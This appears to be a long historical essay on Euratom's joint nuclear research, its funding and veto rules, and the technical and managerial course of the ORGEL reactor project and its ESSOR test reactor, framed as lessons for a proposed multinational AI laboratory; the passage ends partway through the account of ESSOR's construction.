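# Euratom's joint reactor research, why it lost to national programmes, and what that implies for a multinational AI laboratory

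## What Euratom was set up to do, and who paid and decided

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a treaty organisation that Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in Rome on 25 March 1957. It began work in January 1958, alongside the European Economic Community (the Common Market). The founders expected nuclear power to become an essential source of energy, but their countries had almost no nuclear industry, so they gave Euratom a research budget, laboratories and the job of helping to create that industry. Its main project was ORGEL, a power reactor that European firms were to build. Ministers of the six states abandoned ORGEL in June 1969, before anyone had built a prototype, the first power-producing plant needed to show that the design could be sold. Europe's electricity companies mostly turned to American-type reactors.

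The national programmes' larger budgets, shown below, and stronger industrial backing probably help explain why Euratom's joint research failed. Other factors may also have contributed: the six governments disagreed about what Euratom was for, each could veto its research programmes, and cheap oil soon made nuclear power much less urgent. The relative importance of these causes matters for current proposals for a multinational AI laboratory, which several states would fund and govern together to develop advanced AI. A richer laboratory might do better if Euratom lost mainly because it was poor, but a bigger budget would not have saved Euratom if the cause was how its members made decisions.

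Expectations for Euratom were very high at the start. According to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), an intergovernmental committee under the Belgian minister Paul-Henri Spaak forecast a new technological revolution, driven by atomic energy as an earlier one had been by steam. After the Suez crisis of 1956 threatened Europe's oil supply, three advisers to the governments, known as the three wise men, proposed about 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity within ten years. By 1968 the six countries had 2.2 million. Guzzetti thinks Euratom's purpose changed within two years from leading an industrial revolution to being a research agency to which governments handed their most uncertain projects.

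### The research aims and the hope for a common reactor

Article 4 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957), reproduced in the online archive CVCE, made Euratom's executive, the Commission, responsible for promoting nuclear research in the member states and supplementing it with a programme of Euratom's own. Under Article 5 the Commission could ask governments and firms for their research plans and issue opinions on them, to discourage duplication and draw attention to neglected fields. Under Article 161 these opinions were not binding, so the Commission could not order anyone to start or stop research. A later CVCE essay, *Why the EAEC failed*, claims that the treaty provided for neither the pooling nor the coordination of research. That slightly understates Article 5, though a government could ignore the Commission without penalty.

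The treaty's fifth annex (published separately by CVCE as *Treaty establishing the EAEC*, 1957) left the choice of reactor type to a group of experts, who were to compare the national programmes and then advise the Commission. The plan was to build "three or four low-power prototypes" and to take a share in three power reactors, for instance by supplying fuel.

Ownership would have made such a reactor European. According to a working paper for the European Parliament, completed in 2001, the Commission was to control the patents and production licences for a series of designs from Euratom's laboratories. Under Article 12 of the treaty, any member state or firm able to use a Euratom patent was entitled to a non-exclusive licence, so a company in Milan or Munich could have built the common reactor on the same legal footing as one in Paris. The French planner Jean Monnet and his allies thought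 this was feasible because they saw nuclear energy as "virgin territory", a field without national interests to defend. The working paper calls that a mistake. France already had a large stake in nuclear energy before anyone proposed Euratom, and West Germany and Belgium had strong preferences of their own.

### Who paid and who voted

Member states' contributions funded Euratom. Article 172 sets one scale of contributions for administration, safety control and health protection, and another for research and investment. The two are easy to confuse, and they differ most for the medium-sized and small states. The table gives both scales, each state's votes on the yearly research budget, and its contribution to the first research programme. The last column is calculated from the programme's total of 215 million units of account (u.a.), the bookkeeping currency of the European Communities, each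 worth one US dollar in the 1960s.

| State | Administrative budget, % | Research budget, % | Votes on the yearly research budget | Share of the first programme, million u.a. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 28 | 30 | 30 | 64.5 |
| France | 28 | 30 | 30 | 64.5 |
| Italy | 28 | 23 | 23 | 49.5 |
| Belgium | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9 | 21.3 |
| Netherlands | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7 | 14.8 |
| Luxembourg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

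Article 173 allowed levies collected by Euratom itself to replace the contributions, but only if all six governments agreed and then ratified the change at home. They never gave Euratom an income of its own. The older European Coal and Steel Community had one, so it did not have to ask its members for money every year.

When the Council, the body of national ministers, voted on the yearly research budget, each state's share of the votes was roughly proportional to what it paid. A budget needed 67 of the 100 votes, and no state could block one alone. France and West Germany together had 60, so they also needed the support of Italy, Belgium or the Netherlands.

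The yearly budget, however, could only fund research programmes that the Council had already adopted. Unlike the budget, a programme needed a unanimous Council vote under Article 7, on a proposal from the Commission, and could run for no more than five years. Luxembourg, which paid a five-hundredth of the cost, could therefore block a programme just as France could. Only the first programme was exempt from this vote, because the six states had written it into the treaty itself.

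Five years is short for reactor development. ORGEL ran for about ten years without producing a prototype, so a project of that kind had to survive at least one renewal at which any government could end it or demand something in return. When the second programme ran out in 1967, the members could not agree on a successor. Guzzetti reports that they extended the old programme through 1968, adopted no new multi-year programme until February 1973, and could not start anything new in between. Article 7 is still in force. According to EU Monitor, a site that follows European legislation, this is why the Euratom programme that began in 2021 ran for five years, and the European Commission has since proposed a separate programme for 2026 and 2027.

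In practice the veto also spread beyond Article 7. In 1961 Étienne Hirsch, the French president of the Euratom Commission, insisted on his treaty right to inspect French nuclear installations. President de Gaulle refused, and in January 1962 a Gaullist replaced Hirsch. According to Guzzetti, this was when the members accepted that every important Council decision needed the agreement of all six governments.

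The treaty offered one other route for large projects, the joint undertaking (called a "Joint Enterprise" in the 1957 English text). This was a separate legal body that the Council could create to run a single project, with its own statutes and property and, if needed, tax exemptions. The Council could approve most features of a joint undertaking by qualified majority, but it needed unanimity to contribute Euratom's own money or admit a non-member country. For twenty years the members used joint undertakings only for a few power stations that national companies were building anyway.

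### Two programmes and how their size compares

The ceiling for the first programme, for 1958 to 1962, was 215 million u.a. The treaty, Guzzetti's history and Euratom's own staff all give that figure, and Guzzetti's breakdown adds up to it exactly:

- 66 million for laboratories and equipment;
- 60 million for prototype reactors;
- 46.6 million for outside contracts;
- 34.4 million for a high-flux reactor, which tests materials by bombarding them with neutrons;
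- 8 million for documentation, information and training.

Euratom's research director, Jules Guéron, and his colleague J. C. Leny told a nuclear congress in New York in June 1962 that Euratom's budget was well under a quarter of what the member states would have spent on similar work over the same five years (*Euratom's Research Activities*). Since Euratom had 215 million u.a., national spending came to more than 860 million. This supports the explanation that Euratom lost because it had less money, but less strongly than it first appears to, because national spending was divided among six programmes of very unequal size. If that spending was four to six times Euratom's, the average national programme had between 143 and 215 million. Euratom was therefore at least as well funded as the average member's programme, and poor only compared with the largest.

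Euratom still had 20.5 million u.a. unspent at the end of the five years. Guéron and Leny say that preparation took more than two of those years, so most of the spending fell in the last two and a half. Guzzetti blames the governments, which were slow to decide where to put the laboratories, and a shortage of nuclear scientists, for whom Euratom had to compete with the same governments.

For the second programme, 1963 to 1967, Guéron and Leny asked for 480 million. The Council approved 425 million, according to a press notice from the same month, the European Community Information Service's *Euratom gets approval for new $425 million atomic research program* (1962). Other totals in circulation are compatible with this one. The European Union's research database, CORDIS, gives a starting total of 445.5 million in *Second research and training programme (Euratom)*, which is the 425 million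 of new money plus 20.5 million left over. Revisions in 1965 and 1967 brought the total to 455 million. The 1965 revision added only 5.5 million, although the Commission had asked for 50 million to cover rising prices.

### Laboratories, contracts and associations

Euratom spent its research money in three main ways. It ran its own laboratories, the Joint Research Centre, at Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in West Germany, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands. It paid universities, institutes and companies to do specific research under contract. It also signed association contracts, under which it joined an existing national project, paid part of the cost, sent its own staff and shared in the management and results.

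According to Guzzetti, outside work absorbed about 350 million u.a. from 1958 to 1967, more than half of Euratom's research budget. The 850 research contracts took only 30 per cent of that sum, an average of about 124,000 u.a. each, and some lasted a few months and cost a few thousand. Nearly all the rest went to 70 association contracts, a form the treaty had not explicitly provided for, at about 3.5 million each. Euratom also bought into seven power stations, at small cost, in exchange for technical knowledge. On average Euratom paid 40 per cent of an association's budget and the partner paid 60. A good part of the joint money therefore went into national laboratories, to projects that a national body had begun and for which it still paid the larger share.

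This arrangement makes the contest between joint and national research less clear-cut. Guéron and Leny defended it, arguing that Euratom could help national projects but needed its own laboratories and expertise to judge them wisely.

### Fair return

All three channels raised the question of which country the money went to. "Fair return" (*juste retour*) is the demand that each state get back in contracts and jobs what it pays into a joint budget. The treaty contains no such rule. Guzzetti traces the demand to Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which suspected that they were paying for research only French and German industry could use. France and Germany were building up national nuclear industries. If there was to be no European industry, the other members wanted their contributions back as orders for their own firms and work for their own institutes. France answered that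 the smaller countries could expect to receive knowledge, and that contracts should go to the most experienced centres, most of which were in the larger countries.

Both positions were reasonable for the governments that held them, and probably no formula would have satisfied everyone. Under the treaty's scale of contributions, the Netherlands owed about 29 million of the second programme's 425 million u.a., and the programme set aside 27.5 million for the laboratory at Petten. West Germany owed 127.5 million and had a laboratory with a budget of 28 million. France owed the same as West Germany but had no laboratory, so it could recover its money only through contracts and associations. These figures do not prove that anyone matched budgets to contributions, and a laboratory does not spend all its money in its host country. But every finance ministry could do the same calculation, and under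 Article 7 each government had a veto when the programme came up for renewal.

### What a reactor needs, and why natural uranium appealed

A reactor gets its heat from fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and the reaction sustains itself if on average one of these splits another nucleus. The fuel is usually uranium, but only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Newly released neutrons also move too fast to split it efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows them down. Most also contain a coolant, a liquid or gas that carries the heat away to make steam.

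The choice of moderator largely decides the choice of fuel, because some moderators absorb more neutrons than others. Ordinary water absorbs so many that natural uranium cannot keep the reaction going. A light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant, therefore needs enriched uranium, in which an enrichment plant has raised the share of uranium-235. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons, and so does heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Reactors with either moderator can run on natural uranium, but they have few neutrons to spare, so every tube and metal sheath in the core must absorb almost none. Heavy water is also expensive to make.

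By about 1965, two types of reactor were already running in power stations, American light-water reactors and French and British gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors. Heavy-water designs such as ORGEL were at an earlier stage. Most engineers in Europe expected fast breeders to replace all of these eventually. Fast breeders have no moderator and produce more fissile material than they consume.

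To develop a new family of reactors, physicists first build a critical experiment, a very low-power assembly that shows whether there are enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. They then need a test reactor to expose fuel and components to realistic heat and radiation, a prototype that generates electricity, and finally a series of commercial plants. Guéron and Leny judged in 1962 that none of the reactors completed by then in the six countries qualified as a prototype. They estimated that a new family would cost up to 400 million dollars, from first experiment to industrial model.

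That figure was large relative to Euratom's budgets. The first programme had 60 million u.a. for prototypes, at most 20 million for each of the three or four that the treaty foresaw. The second programme could have paid for one complete reactor family and almost nothing else, but the Council divided it among eighteen headings. Euratom had too little money for the range of work its members wanted. It is less certain that it had too little for a single reactor, because the members never tried to concentrate the budget that much.

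Natural uranium appealed to European planners largely for political reasons. In the 1950s the United States had a monopoly on enriched uranium and the knowledge needed to make it. Spaak's committee had proposed a European enrichment plant, but the Americans offered to sell Europe all the fuel it might need, and Euratom's founders dropped the plan. The United States banned any military use of its fuel and attached strict controls, though it left the inspections to Euratom. A country with natural-uranium reactors could avoid these restrictions. This suited France, which could mine its own uranium and wanted no outside limits on its weapons programme.

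The other five member states had no weapons programme, and CVCE's essay describes them as indifferent to the French argument about independence. They cared more about the price of electricity, and American reactors running on American fuel looked cheaper. Guéron and Leny nonetheless listed independence first among their aims for ORGEL. They wanted Europe to be able to operate the reactor "without any outside help" and without needing enriched uranium.

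## The ORGEL reactor: why the design was chosen and how well it worked

France and Britain had been building graphite reactors since the early 1950s, so for its own natural-uranium reactor Euratom looked to heavy water, which in theory would produce cheaper electricity. The fullest account of what followed is *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971). Leny directed ORGEL and Orlowski was his deputy, so they had ten years of their own work to defend. But they call the original reasoning for heavy water "extremely qualitative" and knew of no numerical comparison behind it.

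### Separating the coolant from the moderator

The first heavy-water reactors were used for research or to make plutonium, so their heavy water could stay fairly cool. A power station needs much hotter water, which stays liquid only under high pressure. A natural-uranium reactor also uses up its fuel quickly, so its operators have to change fuel while it is running. That means opening the high-pressure circuit, and any leak loses expensive heavy water.

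Engineers in several countries addressed this problem by keeping the heavy water cool in a low-pressure tank, running tubes through the tank, and pumping a different fluid past the fuel inside the tubes. By 1958–59 they were studying four coolants: liquid sodium, ordinary water, carbon dioxide and organic liquids. The organic liquids were hydrocarbons, chemically related to the heavier parts of crude oil.

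Organic liquids boil at high temperatures, so a pressure below 20 atmospheres is enough to keep them liquid. This allows the use of cheap materials such as aluminium and mild steel. The liquid also picks up little radioactivity, which simplifies the shielding, and its promoters hoped to adopt the oil industry's techniques largely unchanged. Touran (2024), in *The Organic Moderated Reactor Experiment*, lists much the same attractions for OMRE, the American test reactor in the title, which used an organic liquid as both moderator and coolant. The Americans built it to find out whether hydrocarbons could withstand the heat and radiation inside a power reactor.

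### Choosing what no member was developing

Euratom first tried to unite its members behind a single heavy-water variant. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, was already designing a reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, and the German firm Siemens was working for its government on one that used heavy water as both moderator and coolant inside a large steel pressure vessel. Euratom also negotiated an agreement with Canada, which had run heavy-water research reactors since 1945. The agreement expressly covered heavy-water cooling, so it could have brought all the well-funded heavy-water programmes together. The attempt failed. Leny and Orlowski do not explain why, but they think success might have changed the future of heavy-water reactors and of Euratom.

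The Commission then chose organic cooling by elimination, in a June 1959 communication to the Council. Euratom's programme had to complement the national ones, and its five-year budget was about what France spent on nuclear work in one year. Other programmes already covered graphite reactors, heavy-water cooling and gas cooling. The Commission added that organic-cooled reactors qualified for Euratom's joint research programme with the United States, although the reactor was meant to free Europe from outside help.

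Groups in Canada, France, Denmark and Spain had studied organic cooling and thought it promising. But Euratom had picked the design partly because no member was developing it, so no national programme depended on its success. ORGEL would also compete with the French and German heavy-water reactors for the same customers. France approved, since the CEA had already explored parts of the idea. German industry objected that a publicly funded institution had no right to develop power reactors. Leny and Orlowski think this objection probably explains the German government's reserve towards ORGEL, which later turned into opposition.

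### The design and its neutron budget

ORGEL's core was an upright tank of heavy water with several hundred vertical channels. Each channel had a bundle of fuel rods at its centre, and the organic coolant flowed between the rods. A pressure tube held the coolant in, and a thin layer of insulating gas and an outer tube around it kept the heavy water cool. Engineers wanted the coolant to leave the core at about 400 °C, to make the reactor more efficient than the light-water reactors of the time. They chose a mixture of terphenyls, which are molecules with three benzene rings. The mixture melts at about 80 °C, so the pipes had to be heated before the reactor could start.

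The other materials, uranium carbide and sintered aluminium powder (SAP), were newer, and in 1959 both were close to laboratory products. The project eventually chose uranium carbide as fuel because it holds more uranium in a given volume than the more familiar uranium oxide and conducts heat much better. The cladding, the metal sheath around each fuel rod, was made of SAP, which is aluminium containing fine particles of aluminium oxide that keep it strong at temperatures where aluminium would otherwise be too weak. The first designs also used SAP for the pressure tubes.

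All of these materials use up some of the core's few spare neutrons. Physicists estimate the surplus by multiplying four numbers:

k = η × ε × p × f

Here η is the number of neutrons released for each slow neutron the fuel absorbs, and ε accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons. The factor p is the share of neutrons that escape capture while they slow down, and f is the share of slow neutrons that end up in the fuel rather than in the coolant, tubes or moderator. The result, k, is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before, in a core so large that none leak out.

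Four Euratom engineers calculated these numbers for an ORGEL on natural uranium in *Options for a 250 MWe ORGEL Prototype Plant* (Decressin, Lafontaine and colleagues, 1969). The result was 1.292 × 1.038 × 0.891 × 0.920 = 1.099, so 100 neutrons would produce about 110 in the next generation. Leakage, waste products in the fuel and the control system use up most of the extra ten. Only 2 to 4 remain to keep the reaction going as the fuel wears out, and once they are gone the fuel has to come out. Anything in the core that absorbs more neutrons shortens the life of the fuel and raises its cost.

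The coolant was a large part of the problem because its hydrogen absorbs neutrons, so designers used as little of it as they could. In an early version with 19 rods of uranium metal, the fuel filled most of the tube and the rods almost touched, leaving little room for the coolant. Uranium swells under radiation, and Leny and Orlowski calculate that swelling of 2 per cent would have narrowed the coolant's path by 20 per cent and overheated the cladding.

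None of the obvious remedies worked. Spacing the rods further apart required more coolant and lost more neutrons. Adding 1 per cent of molybdenum to stiffen the uranium used up nearly one neutron in a hundred, between a quarter and a half of the 1969 design's margin for wear. Removing the fuel earlier made it too expensive. The designers then tried a few thick carbide rods, with a graphite jacket to fill the gaps and reduce the liquid needed. They gave this up too after experience at Piqua, a small organic-cooled power reactor in the United States, showed that the slow-moving liquid around such a jacket was liable to thicken under radiation and jam the fuel in its channel.

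### What the materials tests found

The project began in 1960 with uranium metal as its main fuel and carbide as the alternative. French graphite reactors already used metal, but ORGEL's fuel would have to produce at least three times the power per tonne and reach twice the burn-up. Burn-up is the heat a tonne of fuel yields before operators remove it, measured in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). Under these conditions the metal was likely to swell too much. It also reacted with the aluminium in the cladding to form brittle compounds, so each rod needed a protective layer. Guéron and Leny reported in 1962 that a nickel layer thick enough to last a year would absorb far too many neutrons. Vanadium gave better protection, but it also absorbed neutrons and was difficult to apply. The project dropped metal fuel in 1962.

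Carbide did much better. Contractors, chiefly the firm Nukem, made nine tonnes of it and reached semi-industrial production. Early samples had cracked under radiation, but later ones did not, probably because the makers took more care over internal stresses. The best evidence came from American engineers, who tested SAP-clad carbide in WR-1, a Canadian organic-cooled reactor, and reached a burnup above 16,000 MWd/t. Guéron and Leny had hoped for 8,000 from natural uranium. The American figure comes from Leny and Orlowski, but the Americans also bought large quantities of SAP from Montecatini, ORGEL's Italian supplier, so they evidently took the material seriously.

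SAP failed as a pressure tube. Montecatini made more than 350 tubes six metres long and cut the share it had to scrap from about half to less than a quarter. The tubes could therefore be made, but the metal stretched slowly under sustained load and could not safely bear the stress that a natural-uranium ORGEL required. Thicker tubes would have held but absorbed more neutrons. After eight years of development, ORGEL's engineers adopted the same safe stress that an American engineer had estimated in 1957 from the few studies then available.

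In 1967–68 they replaced SAP with a zirconium alloy for the tubes but kept SAP for the cladding. They had rejected zirconium in 1959 because it absorbs hydrogen from hot organic liquid and becomes brittle. In about 1962–63, Canadian researchers overcame this problem by using improved alloys and a coolant with a little water and almost no chlorine. ORGEL therefore came to rely on Canadian research for one of its main components. Decressin and colleagues expected zirconium tubes to leave the design's main characteristics unchanged.

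### OMRE, WR-1 and the coolant

OMRE started up in September 1957 and ran well at first. Then impurities in the coolant caused deposits to build up on its heat-exchange surfaces, and the Americans shut it down in June 1963. Over the next few years engineers learned that the coolant had to be about ten thousand times purer than they had first assumed.

Leny claims that Euratom and the Canadians had foreseen the trouble. Orlowski, in the technical annex to the same history, writes that everyone expected another good year at OMRE to settle the matter. Orlowski's version is easier to believe, because Guéron and Leny themselves said in 1962 that there had been no data on mineral impurities in organic coolants in 1960.

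WR-1 showed that fouling could be cured. Leny and Orlowski write that it went into service in November 1965 and ran successfully for four years on highly purified coolant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Heavy Water Reactors* (2002) dates its start to 1970 and its closure to 1985. The earlier start is probably correct, because Decressin and colleagues report that fuel in WR-1 had reached a burnup of 10,000 MWd/t by the end of 1967. In that case the reactor worked for about twenty years. Because no one connected with ORGEL ran it, WR-1 is the strongest independent support for organic cooling.

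WR-1 is weaker support for the ORGEL design as a whole. It was a test reactor, its standard fuel was uranium oxide in zirconium alloy, and from about 1966 the Canadians used a different organic liquid that did not need heated pipes. They used ORGEL's combination of carbide and SAP in WR-1 only as an experiment.

The coolant's second weakness was that radiation steadily breaks its molecules down, so operators have to remove the heavy residue and add fresh liquid. This proved affordable. Decressin and colleagues put the cost at 0.16 to 0.23 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a thousandth of a dollar), out of a total of 5 to 6 mills. They assumed a coolant price of 30 cents a kilogram, half what Guéron and Leny had quoted in 1962, but even at the older price the coolant would have made up less than a tenth of the total.

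Euratom paid for experiments from 1962 to 1968 to measure the rate of breakdown. The results confirmed an estimate available in about 1960, though some experts had preferred a different one. According to Orlowski, the research cost about as much as the difference between the two estimates was worth over the life of one 250-megawatt plant. He concludes that the work made sense only if Europe was going to build a series of ORGELs, with a total capacity of perhaps 10,000 megawatts.

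### The turn to enriched uranium

By 1965 the project's managers accepted that a natural-uranium ORGEL was not good enough. Leny and Orlowski describe its performance as equal to or slightly better than that of other natural-uranium reactors, at a time when a new type needed a clear lead over its rivals. Decressin and colleagues say more bluntly that CANDU, Canada's power reactor cooled by heavy water, could do about as well. ORGEL's new fuel, cladding and coolant would therefore have gained Europe very little if the reactor ran on natural uranium.

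Slight enrichment removed the main constraint, the shortage of spare neutrons. Carbide fuel could withstand a burnup of more than 16,000 MWd/t, but a natural-uranium core ran out of spare neutrons at about 7,000. With more uranium-235 in the fuel, designers could leave it in for longer. They could also use more coolant, which let them draw more heat from each channel and build a smaller core. Decressin and colleagues compared three plants, each with a gross output of 250 megawatts of electricity.

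| | Natural uranium | Enriched, for performance | Enriched, for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel, % | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| k, fresh fuel in a hot core | 1.099 | 1.250 | 1.202 |
| Average burn-up, MWd/t | 6,900 | 14,900 | 13,200 |
| Fuel channels | 424 | 220 | 216 |
| Heavy water, tonnes per megawatt | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Stable without active control | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of electricity, mills per kWh | 5.95 | 4.92 | 5.03 |

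Enrichment cut the cost of electricity by 15 to 17 per cent, mostly because the plant itself was cheaper. The comparison between the columns is more reliable than the totals, because the engineers scaled up estimates from 1962–63, assumed a mature design instead of a first prototype, and left out insurance, operation and maintenance. All three plants also had a coolant outlet temperature of 355 to 365 °C, below the 400 °C of the original specification.

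The enriched designs improved on the original but would have made ORGEL dependent on the United States for fuel. Neither could run on natural uranium. They needed only slight enrichment, but in 1959 the Commission had told the Council that Europe could get enriched uranium on economic terms only through its agreement with the United States. Decressin and colleagues mention mixing natural uranium with plutonium from used fuel as an alternative, but nobody had fully tested such fuel.

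The original plan had not been fully independent either, because Europe would have had to build heavy-water plants or buy heavy water from the Americans. A 250-megawatt ORGEL needed about 250 tonnes of it on natural uranium, while the enriched versions needed 100 to 115 tonnes. Enrichment therefore reduced the dependence on heavy water but created a dependence on enriched fuel, which was worse because a power station buys most of its heavy water once but needs fuel for as long as it runs.

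Guéron and Leny had allowed for this in 1962, when they wrote that enrichment was not necessary but not ruled out. The industrial group that designed a prototype in 1968 also chose enriched fuel, at 1.28 per cent. Balz, Chambaud and colleagues (1969), in *Orientation Study on the Economic Potential of an ORGEL Power Plant*, describe its fuel as bundles of 18 carbide rods clad in SAP. Leny and Orlowski claim that a 250-megawatt prototype was too small to work on natural uranium, but their own engineers had just designed one of that size that did. That design was more expensive, and by then cost mattered more to the project than independence.

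### Safety, and the parts nobody tested together

In a pressure-tube reactor, a bursting tube might break its neighbours. To test this, ORGEL's engineers built a full-scale rig, weakened a SAP tube along a metre and a half of its length, and filled it with organic liquid at 425 °C until it split. The outer tube held and kept its shape. They then weakened both tubes of one channel, and the adjacent channels suffered no dangerous damage. These are among the project's most convincing results because the engineers tested the failure itself at full size.

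Losing the coolant was a harder problem. The organic liquid absorbs neutrons, so if it drains away, more neutrons reach the fuel and the power rises. On the most pessimistic calculation this could happen in two or three tenths of a second, too fast for ordinary safety rods. The engineers studied how a channel drains and developed a quicker shutdown system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Leny and Orlowski consider the problem solved.

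A milder form of the same effect made two of the three 1969 designs unstable. When their power rose, the reaction tended to speed up further, and the control system had to hold it back. The third design avoided this by using thicker rods and less heavy water, but its margin was small. Decressin and colleagues thought a dependably stable core would need even less heavy water. They had also calculated the effects of temperature without measuring them in a hot core. Equipment for measuring them at up to 300 °C came into use only in 1969, as the project closed.

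Other safety questions remained open. A large leak of hot coolant could form an explosive vapour. An experiment was under way to find out how likely this was, but it ended with the programme before producing an answer. In tests on rats, the unused coolants were at most moderately toxic, but nobody had tested coolant that had been used in a reactor.

The most serious gap was that Euratom never irradiated a complete ORGEL channel, with fuel, cladding, tube and coolant working together at full size. It had built a test reactor at Ispra, ESSOR, largely for this purpose. After long delays, ESSOR reached full power in June 1969, the month the project ended, but its organic circuits were not yet in use. The industrial group had asked urgently for these tests when it delivered its prototype design.

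Leny and Orlowski conclude that ORGEL's technical potential was good throughout. Du Pont's *Large Heavy-Water-Moderated Power Reactors* (1964), a study for the United States Atomic Energy Commission, supported at least part of that conclusion. It found that companies could design and build very large heavy-water plants with either heavy-water or organic cooling. In the same year the Atomic Energy Commission began its own organic-cooled heavy-water project, which it gave up in 1967. But Du Pont assessed designs on paper, and Guéron and Leny had warned in 1962 that such feasibility studies mislead badly when they rest on too little nuclear and engineering data. ORGEL's tests justify the narrower claim that organic cooling and the fuel worked, but the version that made economic sense needed enriched uranium, and no one knew how a whole plant would perform.

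No one has since built an organic-cooled power station with a heavy-water moderator. According to the IAEA, ten countries started heavy-water programmes, but only Canada's design with heavy-water cooling became a commercial product. Organic cooling doesn't explain why the others did not, because engineers also built and ran prototypes cooled by gas and by boiling ordinary water, and those designs did not reach the market either.

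## ORGEL as a project: ten years from choice to closure

Organic cooling and the carbide fuel both worked, so ORGEL's technology does not by itself explain why the project ended without a prototype. The way Euratom ran the project may explain more. Most of the evidence on that comes from Leny and Orlowski, mainly Leny, who blamed the institutions above him for ORGEL's delays. He gives enough dates and sums to check his conclusions, and some of them look weaker once checked.

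### A reactor project with a laboratory to fill

On 28 April 1959 the Scientific and Technical Committee, twenty experts who advised the Commission, discussed the research programme that included ORGEL. According to Gerlini's *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land* (2024), the committee approved Ispra as Euratom's main laboratory the same day. Italy was still building a nuclear research centre there, on Lake Maggiore. The Commission then tied the reactor to the laboratory, telling the Council that the prototype programme would need so many people and so much money that its other priority research had to develop around it.

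Gerlini, who worked from Euratom's archives, also found a possible Italian origin for organic cooling that Leny does not mention. Enrico Medi, the Italian vice-president of the Euratom Commission, proposed Ispra in 1958, and the first reactor in his plan used an organic liquid as its moderator. Italy's nuclear research committee and the chemical company Montecatini were already studying that type. ORGEL was a different design, moderated by heavy water, but Montecatini later supplied its SAP and helped design its test reactor. Officially, the Commission chose organic cooling by elimination, but the host country's interest in organic liquids may also have influenced the choice.

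Work on ORGEL began on 1 October 1959, before Euratom had a laboratory for it. Italy handed over Ispra on 19 July 1960, several months late, because ratifying the transfer took longer than planned. Meanwhile, Euratom was recruiting 2,500 people of different nationalities and inventing its procedures as it went.

Leny thinks the project should have had a single aim, to build a working reactor as fast as possible with the best resources in the six countries, though he concedes in a footnote that in 1959 even the best would not have been good enough. But ORGEL also had to give Ispra's scientists something to work on. In return, the laboratories were supposed to put ORGEL first, and the project held part of their equipment budget to encourage them to do so. It paid for much of Ispra's fitting-out in 1961 and 1962. Some laboratories did specialise in ORGEL, but others preferred more general research.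 At its peak in 1965–66, the project had just over 400 people working on it, about 35 per cent of Ispra's scientific and technical staff.

The project could have made up for a slow start at Ispra by hiring other laboratories, as it had at the beginning, but fair return made that difficult. By 1961 the member states were applying the principle to each project as well as to Euratom's budget as a whole. The test for each project was much stricter. Across the whole budget, a country with few ORGEL contracts could recover its money through contracts in fast reactors or biology, but only a few organisations had the skills ORGEL needed, and they were not spread among the six countries in proportion to contributions.

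In July 1962 Euratom introduced a contract-award procedure that Leny describes as enormously lengthy. From 1964 the budget listed ORGEL's outside contracts and its research at Ispra under separate headings. Funding for outside contracts then shrank to zero, so ORGEL came to depend on Ispra, the laboratory it was supposed to be building up.

### Three years to decide on a test reactor

ORGEL's managers knew from the first month that they had to test fuel in a reactor before anything else. No reactor in the six countries could do this properly. BR-2, a Belgian test reactor at Mol, had holes wide enough for an ORGEL channel, but their usable length was under 50 centimetres. The fuel bundles in the ORGEL plants that Decressin and colleagues later designed were 80 centimetres long. The Canadians tested some samples in one of their reactors, but that arrangement was inflexible.

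The managers therefore proposed building a test reactor, ESSOR (from the French for "ORGEL test"). A ring of enriched-uranium fuel would supply neutrons to a central zone with room for twelve full-length channels. Each channel would stand in heavy water and could have its own coolant circuit. Engineers could then run a complete ORGEL channel under realistic conditions without building a power station.

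The specification was ready in September 1960, and the Commission sent it to nine firms on 28 October. Eight replied, two or three of them clearly more experienced than the rest. Instead of picking one of these, the Commission asked for multinational consortia, because it did not want firms from a single country to build ESSOR, the only construction job of its size in the programme. Two consortia had formed by January 1961 and submitted designs in May. On 27 July the Commission chose the design by GAAA, a French firm, and Interatom, a German one.

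Deciding whether to build it then took more than fourteen months. Some experts wanted to fit test circuits into BR-2 or the new reactor at Petten instead. Others wanted a small experimental reactor of 40 megawatts (thermal), cooled entirely by organic liquid. The small reactor would have been the quickest way to prove that the whole concept worked, but ORGEL's managers thought it too much of a gamble while the pressure tubes, the fuel and the method of cleaning the coolant were all unproven.

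Canada's experience suggests that they were right. The Canadians were designing an organic-cooled prototype at the time, and could fall back on the fuel and tubes of their CANDU reactor if the new ones failed. They still dropped the prototype in September 1961 for what became WR-1, a test reactor much like ESSOR, and took only six weeks to decide on the replacement.

Euratom consulted its experts again, and in the spring of 1962 a committee from all six countries voted unanimously for ESSOR. That July the Council approved the second five-year programme, but only after cutting 10 million u.a. from ORGEL's share at the last minute, which ruled out also building test circuits in BR-2. On 10 October 1962 the Commission decided to build ESSOR. By Leny's count, 29 months had passed since ORGEL's managers first asked for test facilities as soon as possible, and he believes the project never recovered.

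### Building ESSOR under Euratom's rules

The Commission engaged GAAA and Interatom, now joined by Montecatini, as "industrial architect", which meant that they designed the plant and coordinated the work while the Commission signed the supply contracts. A single main contractor would have picked the suppliers itself, but the Commission wanted to make that choice. Despite several warnings from the architect, it spent eight months deciding how to divide up the contracts for ESSOR's control system before it could start awarding them. Leny does not say why the decision was difficult, but fair return gave the Commission good reason to care which country's firms got the orders.

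The Council's budget experts feared that Euratom would spend its five-year allocation too fast, so they insisted that each annual budget stay close to a fifth of the total. They gradually extended the rule to every heading and even to single items. A reactor project cannot spend money that evenly, because most of the large orders go out in the year or so after the decision to build. Euratom's lawyers and accountants had to devise a way to commit money to each contract in instalments. Leny thought this wasted time and achieved nothing.

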